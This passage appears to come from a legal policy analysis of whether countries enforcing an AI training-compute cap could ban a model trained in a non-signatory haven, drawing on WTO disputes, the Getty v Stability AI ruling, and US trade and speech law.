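The two rulings give the parties some support for defending a ban on Model H, but they weaken the case for certifying countries rather than individual models. Refusing a small model because its developer's government has no cap closely resembles refusing turtle-safe shrimp from an uncertified country. A developer in the haven would need a way to prove that its model complied, as an importer can for goods linked to Xinjiang. The parties should also offer the haven serious negotiations and reasonable notice before closing their markets. *US–Gambling* does not remove that need, because the Appellate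 Body there was deciding whether the ban was necessary, whereas in *US–Shrimp* the lack of talks made the discrimination unjustifiable.

The comparison is imperfect because the two measures would rely on different exceptions. The United States relied on the exception for conserving natural resources, which requires only that a measure "relate to" conservation. A ban on Model H would have to rely on the exceptions for protecting life or maintaining public order, which apply a stricter test of necessity.

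### Would the ban pass the necessity test?

Trager and colleagues think trade restrictions on uncertified countries would probably pass the legal test "as long as they are effective at mitigating risks from AI". They think it is safe to assume that the public interest is important enough, and argue that its importance would help justify a severe restriction. They accept that how much a ban would reduce the risks, and whether a milder measure would work as well, depend on the ban's design. Critics of import bans disagree with them on these two questions.

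Whether a milder measure exists depends on what the parties say the ban is for. If they say it protects their own people from dangerous uses of AI, the haven could reply that the parties should test every model to the same standard, as the EU AI Act does for foreign and domestic providers. Model H might pass, and a total ban would then be hard to defend.

If the aim is instead to discourage anyone anywhere from training models above the cap, testing Model H would not serve it, and the haven would have to propose another alternative. It might suggest controls on chips, but those also restrict trade, and they come too late for a haven that already has 10,000 H100s. The parties would have a stronger case on alternatives, but they would have to show that losing customers changes what developers do, and the evidence for that is indirect.

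Coalition governments could defend a ban without waiting for statistics. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may show a likely "material contribution" through projections or well-supported reasoning. A panel might consider a projection like the revenue calculation given earlier, which would help a large coalition that enforced its ban well. If a small coalition enforced a ban poorly, a panel could reasonably doubt that the ban did anything except protect local firms.

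The conclusion that a ban would probably be lawful is plausible if a large coalition judges each model by its compute and enforces the ban against its own companies. It is too optimistic if the coalition is small, if the ban covers everything from uncertified countries, or if the ban also covers goods made with Model H's help, which would restrict far more trade.

### Claims of national security

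Governments can avoid the necessity test by invoking security. Trager and colleagues point out that the WTO agreements let a government take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. In the main GATT provision, a list of circumstances follows those words: the action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar list. For many years the United States and others argued that no panel could review such a claim.

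*Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019) tested whether a WTO panel can review a government's claim that a trade restriction protects its security. After relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods by road and rail across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia replied that the panel had no power over the matter because it concerned Russia's security.

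The panel disagreed with Russia about the panel's power to review the case but ruled in Russia's favor. It held that judges can decide whether an emergency exists, and that political or economic differences alone do not amount to one. An emergency means something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or heightened tension, and the hostilities with Ukraine easily met that standard. Within an emergency, a government has wide freedom to define its security interests if it acts in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection with them.

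A party could not block Model H just by calling it a security threat. The security exception might well apply if the haven were a hostile power that had used the model for cyberattacks. It would be much harder to invoke against a friendly state that had declined to sign the cap and whose developer sold the model to accounting firms. In 2022 another panel rejected the American claim that worldwide overproduction of steel and aluminium was an emergency in international relations. A block based on fear that somebody may one day build an uncontrollable model would face a similar difficulty, because that fear concerns a general danger rather than a breakdown in relations between particular states.

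A separate clause protects measures that carry out a state's obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. A treaty among the parties would not be enough to bring the ban within that clause. A binding Security Council resolution could do so, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

### What a haven could win at the WTO

Even a clear breach might have few consequences. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which usually leaves the dispute unresolved. The United States did so after the steel ruling. Dozens of WTO members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

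A complainant that wins also needs a way to pressure the losing country to comply. The United States never changed its laws after losing to Antigua. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, but arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth only up to $21 million a year. A small haven would probably fare no better, while a large one could impose tariffs without waiting for a panel to rule.

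Regional trade agreements could matter more than WTO rules. Some, such as the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, specifically forbid discrimination against digital products from other members, including computer programs, and have their own panels to settle disputes. A party that shares such an agreement with the non-party where the model was trained would also need to check whether the agreement's exceptions allow a block.

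### When a foreign-trained model counts as an import

Companies generally cannot rely on WTO rules in American or EU courts, so they would challenge the wording of the party's own law. A British copyright case shows how important that wording can be.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model whose training data included photographs from Getty's websites. But British copyright law applies to copying in Britain, and Getty accepted it had no evidence that any training took place there. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claims about training shortly before closing submissions.

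Getty's remaining claim was about imports. British law forbids people to import or distribute an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The definition covers an imported article if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement", as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition. The rule is relevant to a compute cap because it can apply to something made lawfully abroad if making it at home would have been unlawful.

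In the High Court's ruling of 4 November 2025, the judge, Joanna Smith, first held that a set of weights could be an "article", because the statute treats electronic storage as copying and courts should read old laws to cover new technology.

The judge then held that the model was not an infringing copy, because an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip that briefly held a copied work was an infringing copy only while it held the work. On the evidence before the court, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures. Training on the pictures had changed the weights, but she considered this irrelevant. When Getty's lawyers warned that companies could infringe abroad and import the results, she answered that Parliament could not have meant the rule to cover a model that was not itself a copy.

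University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train their models abroad. A few days after the UK ruling in Getty's case, a Munich court reached a different result and held OpenAI liable over song lyrics. The Munich case depended on whether the model had stored the lyrics, and Getty never alleged that a model had stored its pictures.

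Getty's appeal could still change the law. In December 2025 the High Court granted permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) because the point was new, important and had a real prospect of success. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. As of early December there is no sign of a published ruling.

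The lawyers Popple and Acton think the appeal could go either way. The definition does not explicitly require the article to contain a copy, but without that requirement, anything made with the help of a copied work might infringe. The court could also reject the claim by holding that an "article" must be a physical object. Latham & Watkins argue for that reading, because EU law that still applies in Britain limits the relevant right to tangible things.

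A ban on haven-trained models could avoid Getty's main difficulty. A party could forbid the import of any article whose production at home would have broken the compute cap. Model H's weights would be an article on the High Court's view, and training them at home would have broken the cap. The ban would not use the word "copy", so it would not matter that the weights do not record how many FLOP the developer used.

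Hosted access is a harder problem. Stability offered Stable Diffusion both as a download and through a website that ran on servers outside Britain. The High Court found that the downloads, perhaps millions of them, were imports, and that Stability was responsible for distributing several versions. But website customers received only pictures generated abroad, never the model itself, so the model was not imported and Stability could not be liable under these rules.

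Popple and Acton expect the hosted version to escape liability even if Getty wins. Taylor Wessing (2025) predicts that developers will keep their weights on foreign servers. An import ban with the same wording would therefore encourage Model H's developer to offer only hosted access, which is where a ban could remove the most revenue.

### American courts on files and speech

The leading American case supports the opposite conclusion on downloads. ClearCorrect, which made transparent dental braces, had staff in Pakistan design the successive positions of a patient's teeth on a computer. They sent the digital files to Texas, where the company printed models of the teeth and shaped the braces. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the International Trade Commission, which can block unfair imports of "articles", ordered ClearCorrect to stop bringing in the files.

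In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court overturned the order by two votes to one. It held that "articles" are material things, so the Commission has no power over electronic transmissions. On that reading, the Commission could stop Model H on a portable drive but not the same file sent over the internet. American law on forced labour also applies to "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise", so a compute law that copied the Xinjiang rules word for word might not cover electronic transmissions either.

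The president has broad emergency powers over foreign commerce, but the Berman Amendment of 1988 bars using them to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Congress extended the exemption in 1994 to cover any format or means of transmission. Federal judges relied partly on it in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials. Published weights seem more like a book than a hosted service does, and Treasury rules generally don't protect material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, which would exclude most chatbot answers. The legality of an emergency order would therefore be most doubtful for open weights.

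Congress can avoid the Berman Amendment by passing a new law, but that law must still comply with the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a less obvious case, since nobody can learn a developer's ideas by reading 200 billion numbers. But researchers publish and study weights, and the Supreme Court has recognised since 1965 that Americans have a right to receive publications from abroad.

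A compute cap applies regardless of what a model says, and courts are usually more lenient with such rules than with censorship of particular views. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution, accepting the government's concern about the data of 170 million users. That concern would not justify banning a copy of Model H that ran on an American company's own servers and sent nothing abroad. The government would have to show that the ban served another important purpose, presumably deterrence, without restricting much more speech than necessary. A ban on commercial hosting would have a fair chance of being upheld, but a ban on a university posting the weights for other researchers would be much more vulnerable, especially if the developer earned nothing from downloads.

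### What the treaty and the statutes would have to say

Much of this uncertainty comes from laws that nobody wrote with AI models in mind, and better drafting could remove it. A party's statute might read roughly as follows:

> No person may supply, host or give access to a covered model for users in this country, even if no copy of the model enters the country. A model is covered if its training, including the training of any weights it descends from, would have exceeded the cap had it all taken place here.

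The first sentence covers downloads and foreign servers without using "import" or "article". The second borrows the best part of the British copyright rule and counts compute cumulatively, so fine-tuning abroad doesn't change whether the ban applies. The statute would also need a rule about knowledge. Stability's own messages helped show that it had reason to know about the photographs, but a firm that buys software containing Model H may have no such warning. Liability could begin once officials had listed the model or the firm had ignored an obvious sign. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the ban itself, and an exemption for research would make it easier to defend.

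The treaty should state that the ban is meant to deter training above the cap, and membership should be open to every WTO member on equal terms. Open membership could help the treaty count as an international standard, and Trager and colleagues argue that trade restrictions are easier to justify when they follow such standards. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a standard as international because countries could join the organization behind it only by invitation. The treaty should also let a developer in a non-party state prove that its model complied, and any exemption for the parties' own companies should be open to foreign companies too.

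An agreement among the parties cannot take away the WTO rights of a haven that has not signed it, so the parties would need a WTO waiver. Members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process's ban on trading rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and have renewed it since. A waiver formally requires the approval of three-quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so a haven inside the WTO could object. Few governments wanted to defend conflict diamonds, but many might support a haven that sold a cheap and useful model.
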